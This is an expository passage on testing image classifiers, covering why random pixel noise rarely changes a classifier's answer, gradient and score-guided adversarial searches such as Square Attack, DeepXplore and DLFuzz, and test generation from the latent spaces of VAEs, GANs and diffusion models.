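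The training experiment by Hein and colleagues gives this position some further support. After training on noise, the CIFAR-10 network had the lowest possible confidence on noise, but its average top score on CIFAR-100 photographs fell only from 0.764 to 0.761, compared with a fall from 0.800 to 0.327 on house numbers. A classifier can therefore pass every noise test and remain overconfident about unfamiliar photographs, particularly when they resemble its training images.

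The opposing argument is that a classifier that answers confidently on static cannot abstain when it should. Hein and colleagues cite driving and medical diagnosis, where unfamiliar input should prompt the system to call on another sensor or a doctor. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention camera failure, and Nguyen and colleagues imagine an attacker using a patch of noise to get past a face-recognition camera. These scenarios are plausible, but they are not recorded incidents. Camera failure is also a better reason to test black and single-coloured frames than uniform static, because a dead sensor seems more likely to send them. A random-pixel test will never draw such frames.

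The evidence is stronger for unfamiliar scenes. The digit network tested by Hein and colleagues had an average top score of 0.821 on handwritten letters, which could easily appear among the inputs to a digit reader in use. Newer systems still have the problem. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three models that answer questions about pictures were wrong with a confidence above 0.99, and removing the relevant part of the picture hardly changed their answers. A rule that abstains when confidence is low would accept all six answers. The cases were chosen as illustrations, so they do not indicate how common the problem is.

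Random pixels have one practical advantage over photographs as a test of abstention, because the tester knows the right verdict without looking at the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from Places, which other researchers had used as unfamiliar input for ImageNet classifiers. They found that 59.5% showed something from an ImageNet class, so better classifiers were penalised for recognising it.

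Whether a confident answer to static is a failure depends on what the system is meant to do. If it only classifies images that a person has already confirmed are digits, static is an invalid input and the answer to it has no consequences. If the system has to decide when to abstain, the answer is a failure, and a few dozen noise images are an easy way to look for it. Abstaining on noise is weak evidence that the system will also abstain on a handwritten Q.

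## Why does random noise on a real image rarely change the answer?

When random noise is added to a correctly classified image of a 7, the classifier usually still outputs 7, even when a far smaller change, computed from the network itself, would make it output 1. The gap between the amount of random noise needed to change the output and the size of the computed change grows with the number of pixels.

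### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Suppose the seed image lies at a distance r from the decision boundary, and the boundary is flat. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves an image a distance of 1, and changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.3 moves it 8.4.

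Let u be the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, written as one number per pixel and scaled so that the squares of these numbers add up to 1. If the tester changes the d pixels by n_1, n_2 and so on up to n_d, the image moves towards the boundary by

u_1 n_1 + u_2 n_2 + … + u_d n_d,

and it crosses if this sum exceeds r. The rest of the change moves the image parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the answer.

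In Gaussian noise, each n_i comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The sum is then normal as well. Its variance is σ²(u_1² + … + u_d²), which equals σ² because the squares add up to 1. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability

Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The number of pixels affects the length of the noise, although it does not appear in this formula. The squared change to each pixel averages σ², so the whole change has a length of about σ√d, and in high dimensions nearly every draw is close to that length.

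For a digit with d = 784, r = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, the noise has a length of about 8.4, more than five times the distance to the boundary. But its component along u is typically only about 0.3, so it crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester would need 3.5 million noisy copies on average to find one failure, whereas a single step of 1.5 along u reaches the boundary.

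The failure rate is extremely sensitive to the noise level. Doubling σ to 0.6 raises it to 1 in 160, more than 20,000 times as high, though a person may also struggle to read the digit at that level. Halving σ to 0.15 lowers it to less than 1 in 10^23.

For a given r, adding pixels doesn't change the failure rate if the tester keeps σ fixed. If the tester instead fixes the total length of the noise at 8.4, the failure rate falls from 3.7% with 100 pixels to 3 in 10 million with 784 and about 2 in 10^23 with 3,072. This is because spreading the same length over more directions leaves less of it along u.

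The calculation leaves out the limits on brightness. A pixel cannot be darker than black, so clipping removes the negative half of the noise on a digit's black background. At σ = 0.3, this brightens the background by 0.12 on average, which may move every noisy copy towards the boundary or away from it.

### How much farther random noise has to go

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a related result for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. Fawzi and colleagues considered noise of a fixed length in a uniformly random direction, and found the greatest length at which the noise changes the answer in at most a chosen share of draws, such as 1%. This length is the worst-case distance r multiplied by a factor proportional to √d.

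By the Gaussian formula, a failure rate of 1% requires σ = r/2.33, so the noise is r√d/2.33 long. That is 12.0 times r for a digit and 23.8 times r for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image to a length of 1 and measured both distances for classifiers that separated 4s from 5s or aeroplanes from cars.

| Task | Type of classifier | Worst-case distance | Random-noise distance | Ratio | Ratio for a flat boundary |
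|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 (MNIST) | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 4 or 5 (MNIST) | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 4 or 5 (MNIST) | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Aeroplane or car (CIFAR-10) | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| Aeroplane or car (CIFAR-10) | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 23.8 |
| Aeroplane or car (CIFAR-10) | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 23.8 |

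The ratios are approximate because the worst-case distances are rounded to two decimal places, but the agreement is close even for the curved boundaries. On average, a 4 or 5 in the training set was 0.72 away from the nearest example of the other digit, and the linear classifier tolerated random noise larger than this distance.

Random noise can also fail to expose a classifier that has learnt the wrong thing. In an artificial task from the same paper, the classifier has to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the vertical images and darker in the horizontal ones, so a linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness and ignoring the line. With 2,500 pixels, an invisible change in overall brightness reverses its answer, but random noise has to be at least 15 times as long to do so in 1% of draws.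 A tester who used only the original images and moderate random noise would find no errors.

### Curved boundaries and partly random changes

The proof for linear classifiers does not cover neural networks, because their boundaries are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d relationship still holds if the boundary between each pair of nearby classes curves gently enough. They measured curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The more sharply the boundary bends, the smaller a ball must be to fit without crossing it, and if the boundary is flat, a ball of any size fits.

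They also studied changes that are only partly random. The tester picks m directions at random, then looks for the shortest combination of them that changes the label. With m = 1 this amounts to random noise, and with m = d it is the unrestricted worst case. In between, the shortest step has length about r√(d/m). If m is 1% of d, that is ten times the worst-case distance, which can still be too small to see in a photograph. In that case, the proof requires the boundary to have room for a ball of radius roughly 500r, and the requirement is much stricter for a single random direction.

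The prediction closely matched results on four networks, one trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues searched random sets of directions around 1,000 images for each network, with m ranging from d/4 down to d/100. The average step was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. Individual digits varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 at the smallest m. The match suggests that the boundaries near real images are gently curved. The researchers could not measure the curvature directly, so they drew two-dimensional slices through image space. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different classes met.

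For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor √d is about 390. One of the ImageNet networks classified a picture of a cauliflower as an artichoke after random noise was added, but only when the noise was plainly visible. Even when the directions are chosen at random, searching within ten of them reduces the factor from 390 to about 120, and the change that fooled the network this way was much fainter.

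### What errors under noise reveal about the nearest failure

The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate. If 1% of noisy copies at a given σ produce an error, the boundary must lie 2.33σ from the seed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave an error rate of 1%, then used a guided search to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction.

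Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 5.5. If 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified and the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, since they are about as far from the image as one would expect from the error rate under noise.

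The prediction can be badly wrong for a single image. At σ = 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for poodle errors found one at 0.189, roughly as predicted, but a search that allowed any wrong class found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stronger result about the noisy copies themselves, and it holds for failure regions of any shape. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ^-1(μ) of an error. (Φ^-1 is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ^-1(0.01) is −2.33.) At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. For a given error rate, the median distance to an error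 is largest when the boundary of the failure region is flat.

Accuracy under noise does not always show how close the nearest misclassified image is to the original. Ford and colleagues found an exception in an MNIST network that other researchers had trained on worst-case changes. It withstood small deliberate changes better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

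### When random noise does cause errors

Noise at σ = 0.3 raised the ordinary MNIST network's error rate from 0.8% to 3.1%. That is far more than the 3 in 10 million worked out for a digit at a distance of 1.5 from the boundary. Digits lie at different distances, and the closest ones account for most of the average error rate. A digit at a distance of 0.3, for example, would fail 16% of the time.

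Stronger noise causes many more errors, even in networks trained on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at different noise levels and tested each at the level it was trained on. Accuracy was 96.0% at σ = 0.00625, 90.4% at 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. At σ = 0.15, a tester would find about one error in every four or five noisy images, although the network would get some of those images wrong without noise too. An ImageNet network trained at σ = 0.8 scored 54.0% on images with that level of noise and 72.4% on images without noise. These networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the percentages are not a guide to current classifiers.

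For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 under this noise. A tester who tried ten noisy copies of each image would usually find no errors for the images with the lower rates.

The pattern of the noise can matter more than its length. In another MNIST test, Ford and colleagues kept only the part of the noise that lay along the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. This shortened the noise from about 8.4 to about 3, yet accuracy fell from 96.9% to 63.3%. A single flat boundary cannot explain this, because removing part of the noise can only reduce how far it moves an image towards such a boundary on average. Part of the explanation may be that some of the altered images no longer clearly match their labels. Noise along these directions looks more like pieces of digits than like speckle, and it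 might confuse a person as well.

Good results under noise may not carry over to other changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 scored only 19.4% on images with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7% for a network trained on clean images. The file format can also affect a noise test. An ImageNet network trained on noise scored 57% on the heaviest noise in a standard benchmark when the researchers added the noise directly. It scored 10% on the published versions of the same images, which had been JPEG-compressed, though a person could hardly see the difference.

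Random noise is still a useful check on claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against adversarial examples after other researchers had shown the defences to be ineffective. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a quick test with random noise could have raised doubts about them earlier.

### How feedback overcomes the number of pixels

Repeated noise tests check only the top label and ignore the classifier's scores. Those scores shift a little with every noisy copy, even when the top label stays the same, and a guided search can use the shifts to find a version of the image that gets a different label.

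The most direct signal is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how quickly a score changes as each pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes all the slopes in one pass backwards through the layers. In training, these are slopes for the weights, but a tester keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes for the pixels instead. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the gap between two scores points along u, so one backward pass and a step of slightly more than 1.5 would replace the 3.5 million noisy copies in the earlier example. If the boundary is curved, the tester has to take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

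A tester who can see only the scores can estimate the slopes by increasing one pixel value at a time. This takes 785 runs for a digit, including one on the unaltered image, and 150,529 for a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, which is far slower than exponential growth but still requires a lot of computation for photographs.

Random steps can also reach the boundary if the tester keeps only the useful ones. Suppose the tester adds very faint noise, with σ = 0.001, to the 7 in the earlier example. If the noise shrinks the gap between the scores for 7 and its rival, the tester keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise, the tester discards it. With a linear classifier, about half the steps help, and the average progress per attempt is 0.4σ. The image reaches the boundary after about 3,800 attempts, with a total change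 of length only about 1.9. An ordinary noise test doesn't accumulate progress in this way because it returns to the seed every time.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applied this principle to ImageNet classifiers. The method can change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts by adding random vertical stripes one pixel wide, then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour channel in it to 0.05 above or below its original value. It keeps the new square only if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

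The search could run the classifier up to 10,000 times for each of 1,000 photographs. The failure column gives the share of correctly classified photographs for which the search found no error.

| Classifier | Average runs to an error | Median runs | Searches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

Most of the gain came from feedback. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the search on ResNet-50 with scattered pixels, each shifted up or down independently, instead of squares, and with random speckle instead of stripes as the starting point. It still always succeeded, after an average of 393 runs. The squares and stripes made it about five times faster, probably because a uniform patch can shift the output of the network's small filters more than scattered specks can.

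The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the starting stripes alone changed the answer for at least half the photographs. The search had not yet used any feedback, so this was a test of random noise. Gaussian noise of similar length would have a σ of about 0.05. The researchers chose stripes because they had found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them, so the noise distribution already included information about which changes were likely to work. The rule that random noise on a real image rarely changes the answer holds only for noise without structure that the network responds to.

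A gradient search can also miss failures close to a real image, because some networks have gradients there that are almost zero or point the wrong way. On an MNIST network trained to resist deliberate changes, a gradient search with 100 restarts and a distance limit of 2.5 left accuracy at 36.0%, while a single run of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### DeepXplore and DLFuzz

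*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early testing tool, uses gradients to generate test images. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled seed image on which they all agree. It then follows the gradient to make one network less confident in the shared answer while keeping the others confident, and stops when the networks disagree. At least one answer must then be wrong, so the disagreement serves as the oracle and the tester does not have to label the image. However, this does not identify which network is wrong, and it cannot reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

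DeepXplore also tries to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated above a threshold. Pei and colleagues argue that random tests rarely activate unusual combinations of units. A network that mistakes faces with red noses for cars might pass many tests because hardly any of the photographs show such a face.

DeepXplore limits its changes to ones that could plausibly occur. It can make the whole image brighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left on the original picture but steered right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Across fifteen networks, including some that detect malicious software, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to generate a failing input on a laptop. Not every kind of change needs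 a gradient, however. Changing the brightness moves every pixel by the same amount, so there is only one number to vary, and a tester could cover its range by trying a few hundred levels.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for several networks by comparing one network's answer on the altered image with its answer on the seed. It follows a gradient that raises the scores of the closest rival classes, lowers the original class's score and activates selected neurons. It keeps an altered image as a new starting point if the image increases neuron coverage and remains very close to the seed.

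Guo and colleagues gave DLFuzz and DeepXplore 20 seed images for each of six networks. On average, DLFuzz produced 339% more failing images, with changes 90% smaller, and took 20% less time per failure, though it was slower on the largest network. For one MNIST network, DLFuzz produced 47 failing images and DeepXplore produced 20. The researchers inspected all 366 of DLFuzz's failing images and found that every one still belonged to its original class. The higher count does not necessarily mean more distinct problems, since DLFuzz can produce several failures from one seed, and some may belong to the same failure region.

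### Do failures close to a seed matter?

A common objection to gradient-guided searches is that the exact change they find may never occur in use, because camera noise does not follow a gradient. If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.3 and the boundary is flat, a failure at a distance of 1.5 will appear in about 3 of every 10 million pictures, even if a guided search finds it quickly. The number of failures found by gradient is therefore a poor measure of reliability for a system that faces only this kind of noise. The objection is much weaker in security testing, where an attacker can choose the noise, and it is also weaker for DeepXplore's changes in lighting.

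The failures may also be less artificial than they look. In several two-dimensional slices drawn by Ford and colleagues, gradient search and random noise found errors in the same connected failure region, and the gradient search had reached the region's nearest edge. In other slices, the two errors belonged to different classes. Pei and colleagues report that retraining on DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial images. This suggests the failures contained some useful information about ordinary inputs, though 3% was the best result, not the typical one.

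It is harder to make these searches move far from their seed images. Pei and colleagues point out that adversarial changes have to stay tiny, because after a larger change a person must check whether the label still applies. DeepXplore's lighting and occlusion changes are larger, but they leave the same object in the same pose. These searches therefore miss handwriting styles that are not in the seeds, as random-noise tests do.

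## How does a learned representation change the space being searched?

A generator doesn't need a seed image, unlike noise tests and gradient searches, so it can produce a digit in a style that matches none of the collected images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that searching latent space is more efficient than searching pixel space because latent space has fewer dimensions and its vectors follow a known distribution.

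Using latent vectors also changes the effect of a small step, which can alter the slant of a whole digit instead of the brightness of one pixel. This matters mainly for guided search, since most of the effect on random testing comes from the change in distribution. The number of dimensions matters less than the term "low-dimensional" implies, and some latent spaces have more dimensions than the images generated from them.

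### Training a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a description in latent space, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. Training repeats the following steps for each image x:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent coordinate. These describe a small cloud of vectors, not a single point.
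2. The program draws one vector z from the cloud. It takes a random number ε_j from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate and sets z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j.
3. The decoder turns z into an image.
4. The program calculates a loss, which is high if the new image differs from x or if the cloud differs from a standard normal distribution.
5. The program uses backpropagation to adjust the weights of both networks and reduce the loss. The formula in step 2 makes this possible because all the randomness is in ε_j, so the slopes can pass back through μ_j and σ_j to the encoder.

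For a single image, the loss given by Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, is

L(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the cloud for x, and E is the average over vectors drawn from it. The decoder assigns the original image a probability density p(x|z). The prior, p(z), is usually a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. The term with the logarithm is the reconstruction loss. If the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance, this loss depends only on the squared differences between the pixels of the original image and those of the decoded image.

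The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a normal cloud and a standard normal prior, it equals

½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²).

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.8.

The two terms in the loss have opposing effects. The reconstruction term favours tiny clouds set far apart, because the decoder can then tell exactly which image to reproduce. But a random vector would then usually land in the gaps, where the decoder has had no training. The divergence term widens the clouds and moves them towards the centre. On its own, it would make them all identical, and z would carry no information about x. With both terms, neighbouring clouds overlap, and vectors between two images tend to decode into something plausible. In a two-dimensional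 example by Byun and colleagues, many 4s and 9s share one area, and a vector from that area may decode into something that looks like both.

The tester generates a test image by drawing z from the prior and running only the decoder on it. A conditional VAE also gives the class label to the encoder and the decoder during training, so the tester can later request a class. Speth and colleagues built one for traffic signs that represents the class with 10 numbers, separate from the latent vector. They wanted the latent vector to describe features that any sign can have, such as brightness and size.

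Random draws can still land where the decoder has seen few examples, because the clouds of all the training images together may not match the prior. To address this, Byun and colleagues trained a second VAE on the latent vectors of the first. They drew a vector from the second VAE's prior, decoded it into a latent vector for the first, and decoded that into an image.

### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

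A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator and a discriminator but no encoder. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. Training rewards the generator for producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

GAN images are often sharper than VAE images, partly because the two models are trained differently. If a latent vector fits several photographs equally well, a VAE can minimise its expected squared error by producing their average, which is blurred. A GAN doesn't have to reproduce any particular photograph, and its discriminator can easily learn to reject blur. But Maryam and colleagues note that GANs are harder to train and may produce only part of the variety in the training data. A GAN also has no encoder, so a tester has no direct way to find the vector for a given seed image. Maryam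 and colleagues therefore started their VAE tests from encoded test images and their GAN tests from random vectors with a requested label.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. A program adds Gaussian noise to real images over many steps until almost nothing else is left, and a network learns to predict either the noise or the clean image at each step. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. In a basic diffusion model, the starting noise has one number for each pixel value. If the program adds no further randomness, this noise determines the final image and plays the role of z.

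A latent diffusion model does the same in a compressed space. An autoencoder first learns to compress images. The model then adds and removes noise in the compressed version, and a decoder produces the pixels. Generating large images this way takes less computation. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind, also takes a text prompt, which the tester can use to request a class. But it is still slow. In tests by Maryam and colleagues, it took 961 milliseconds to generate a digit, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for a VAE.

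### A new failure rate

Let G(z) be the image that a generator makes from z. The failure rate of a random-latent test is

θ_G = P(G(z) causes a failure), with z drawn from the prior p(z).

As with random pixels, finding a failure takes an average of 1/θ_G tests, and the number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. A generator changes how likely the tester is to draw each image, but it does not change the classifier or its failure regions. For random pixels, the failure rate was P(legible) × P(misread, given legible), and the first factor was tiny. A good generator brings that factor close to 1. The second factor can change too, because the generator may produce easy and difficult digits in different proportions from real handwriting.

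Speth and colleagues provide direct evidence that the sampling distribution matters. They kept the same generator, with its 16 latent coordinates, and drew each coordinate uniformly between −s and s. For each value of s they generated 8,600 traffic signs, 200 for each of 43 classes, without any search.

| Range s | Signs classified as something other than the requested class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% |
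| 0.5 | 2.15% |
| 1.0 | 7.86% |
| 1.5 | 18.10% |
| 2.0 | 32.77% |

With s = 0, every vector is zero, so the test contains only one distinct image per class, probably a very typical one. Widening the range adds less typical signs, and the classifier makes more errors. Some of these additional errors may come from the generator, because vectors far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images, as Speth and colleagues warn.

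Their default range of s = 1 is also narrower than the prior. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, and s would have to be 1.73 to match the prior's standard deviation of 1. The rate under the prior is therefore probably well above 7.86%.

GAN users can adjust the distribution with a method called truncation. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied it on StyleGAN2 generators, which convert the random vector into an intermediate vector w before making the image. Truncation replaces w with

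w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average intermediate vector and ψ is between 0 and 1. Setting ψ to 0.5 halves the distance to the average and leaves the number of coordinates unchanged.

For MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 generated images as valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with truncation at ψ = 0.6. The accepted images were less varied with truncation, as the average perceptual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. These figures are only a rough guide to how truncation affects random draws, because the samples are small and the images came from a search that also mixed features of different classes.

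### How low-dimensional are latent spaces?

| Generator | Images | Pixel values | Latent numbers | Pixel values per latent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE (Speth and colleagues) | Traffic signs, 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 16 | 768 |
| Two-stage VAE (Byun and colleagues) | MNIST digits | 784 | 32 | 24.5 |
| GAN (Maryam and colleagues) | MNIST digits | 784 | 100 | 7.8 |
| VAE (Kang and colleagues) | MNIST digits | 784 | 400 | 2.0 |
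| Stable Diffusion v1.5, usual size | Colour images, 512 × 512 | 786,432 | 16,384 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 (Maryam and colleagues) | MNIST digits | 784 | 16,384 | 0.05 |

Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 × 512 image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, for a total of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.

Even a coarse grid is feasible only in the smallest of these spaces. Three positions along each of 16 coordinates give 43 million images per class, which a tester could run. With 400 coordinates, the same grid has about 10^191 points. A latent size of 400 also exceeds all the estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST digits, the highest of which was 152.

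Concentration affects latent vectors too. A random vector with 400 standard normal coordinates nearly always has a length between 18 and 22. The zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws practically never come near it.

Maryam and colleagues' digit experiment shows that a generator does not need fewer coordinates than the image has pixels. Stable Diffusion started from 21 times as many numbers as a digit has pixels, and the classifier still gave the requested label to 87 of 100 generated digits, compared with 99 each for the VAE and the GAN. These scores depend on the classifier's own labels, so they measure legibility only indirectly, but random pixels would not produce comparable scores. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion did worse because it was originally trained on colour images.

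A basic diffusion model for MNIST draws 784 independent random numbers, just as a random-pixel test does, and turns them into an image of a digit. The only difference is the network that transforms the noise.

A learned representation must help random testing through the distribution of images it produces, because having few coordinates is not enough. If a tester fixes 16 patterns of static and adds them to a grey background in random proportions, every image depends on only 16 numbers, but practically all the images are still static.

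A generator with thousands of inputs could plausibly use only a few of them in any meaningful way, so that its images vary in far fewer directions. The tester would still have to draw a value for every input, and the smaller number of directions would affect only which images are likely to be produced. This supports the view that a generator helps random testing through its distribution of images rather than by reducing the number of inputs.

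### Why the images fill zero volume

If a generator is smooth and has fewer latent coordinates than its images have pixels, the set of images it can produce has zero volume in pixel space, just as a smooth curve on paper has no area however much it winds.

To see why, take a cube with sides of length 1 in a latent space with d dimensions, and cut it into (1/h)^d small cubes with sides of length h. A smooth generator maps each small cube to a set of images no wider than some constant times h. For digit images with 784 pixels, the volume of each set is therefore at most another constant times h^784, and the total volume is at most a constant times h^(784 − d). If d is less than 784, this bound shrinks to zero as h does. A countable number of unit cubes covers the whole latent space, so the set of all images the generator can produce also has zero volume.

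The generator cannot produce most valid images, because valid digits occupy a positive volume of pixel space while the generator's images form a surface with zero volume. If a tester slightly brightens one pixel of a generated 7, there may be no latent vector that produces exactly the new image. A failure region can even have positive volume and contain none of the generator's images. The surface's zero volume does not make failures rare, because θ_G measures the share of latent draws that fail, not the volume of the failing images.

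Image files allow only 256 brightness levels, so "zero volume" is an idealisation that ignores rounding. The argument also does not apply to Stable Diffusion on digits, because its latent space has more dimensions than the image.

### What a small step changes

Kang and colleagues compared steps in the two spaces by moving gradually from one digit to another. In pixel space, the image a fraction t of the way from x_0 to x_1 is (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1. Halfway along, both digits appear faintly on top of each other. In latent space, the intermediate image is

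D((1 − t)E(x_0) + tE(x_1)),

where E is the encoder and D is the decoder. The intermediate images looked more like natural digits, because the strokes changed shape instead of fading in and out. This was a comparison of examples by eye, so it does not show how often the method works.

The decoder usually turns a small change in one latent coordinate into a coordinated change across many pixels. For example, it might brighten pixels on one side of a stroke and darken those on the other, which shifts the stroke. Random pixel noise could produce the same pattern only by chance.

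This helps in guided search, but it makes no difference when every test uses an independently drawn vector, because the tester doesn't step from one vector to the next.

### Choosing the number of latent dimensions

Kang and colleagues trained VAEs with latent sizes from 1 to 2,000 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size. They encoded and decoded the test images, then counted how many a classifier still labelled correctly. VAEs with very small latent spaces kept typical images recognisable but not unusual ones. Different VAEs turned one oddly written 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9.

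Accuracy rose with latent size and then levelled off, varying by no more than 10% for sizes of 10 and above. It began to fall when the latent space had more than 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in the image, possibly because the extra coordinates added noise and weights to train without adding useful information. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a small size from the range where accuracy has levelled off, because a smaller space makes computation faster and reduces the curse of dimensionality.

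The experiment measured how well the VAEs copied real images, not how good their random images were. A VAE can copy every test digit well and still turn many draws from the prior into shapes that are not digits. Byun and colleagues judged the quality of random images directly, starting with 64 dimensions and halving the number if quality stayed about the same, which left 32 for MNIST. They found it important to use the smallest size that preserved quality, although earlier researchers had argued that VAEs learn to ignore dimensions they don't need. Fewer dimensions can therefore help indirectly, by making a random draw more likely to decode into a realistic image.

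### When the generator cannot copy its training images

More complex images are much harder for a VAE to reproduce. Kang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with a classifier for 10 of its classes. The classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of the original test images, 59.5% after they had passed through a very deep VAE, and 32.6% after they had passed through a simple VAE made of fully connected layers. Random guessing would score about 10%.

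The classifier did not change, so a tester who relied on the original labels would blame it for mistakes that the VAE caused. The better VAE reduces this problem, but training one can take up to 99 GB of graphics memory, so Kang and colleagues used a pretrained model.

Speth and colleagues had to abandon their experiment on the 100-class CIFAR-100 photographs because every image their conditional VAE reconstructed was too blurred to use for testing a classifier. They attribute the blur to the large number of classes and the fine detail. The number of pixels cannot explain it, because a CIFAR-100 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, a quarter as many as the traffic-sign images that the same approach handled with 16 latent numbers. Byun and colleagues had similar trouble with only ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 reconstructions, made from 64 latent numbers, were often too blurred for a person to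 recognise the object.

Other kinds of generator do better. Maryam and colleagues made 100 starting images with each model and counted how many the classifier labelled as intended. On CIFAR-10, the counts were 39 for the VAE, 69 for the GAN and 87 for Stable Diffusion. For ImageNet teddy bears, they were 14, 85 and 87. The VAE images were copies of real test images, while the others were new, so the VAE's low counts again reflect poor reconstruction. The blur is therefore a limit of the VAEs researchers have used for testing, not of latent spaces in general.

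### Representations built by hand

Programmers can also write a compact representation themselves. DeepJanus, a test generator by Riccio and Tonella, represents digits by the control points of Bézier curves, smooth curves used in drawing software. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), uses the same idea in an improved version of their tool DeepHyperion. A tracing program converts a seed digit into an outline made of curves. The tool moves a control point, which bends part of the outline, and converts the result back into a 28-by-28-pixel image. As in latent space, a small step changes the shape of a stroke.

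DeepHyperion also sorts its images into a feature map, a grid whose axes are properties that people can name. To choose the properties, three assessors rated 600 MNIST digits, and Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for measurements that matched the ratings. The correlation with the ratings was 0.67 for boldness (measured by the number of light pixels), 0.90 for gaps between strokes, and 0.43 for rotation. They dropped smoothness because its correlation was only 0.05 and the assessors had not fully agreed on what it meant.

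Each cell of the map keeps the image that causes a failure or comes closest to causing one. In one example, the map showed that a classifier had trouble with thin strokes. A latent coordinate rarely has a meaning as clear as stroke thickness. The map organises the results but does not replace the control points, so the images on a two-axis map can still vary in more than two ways.

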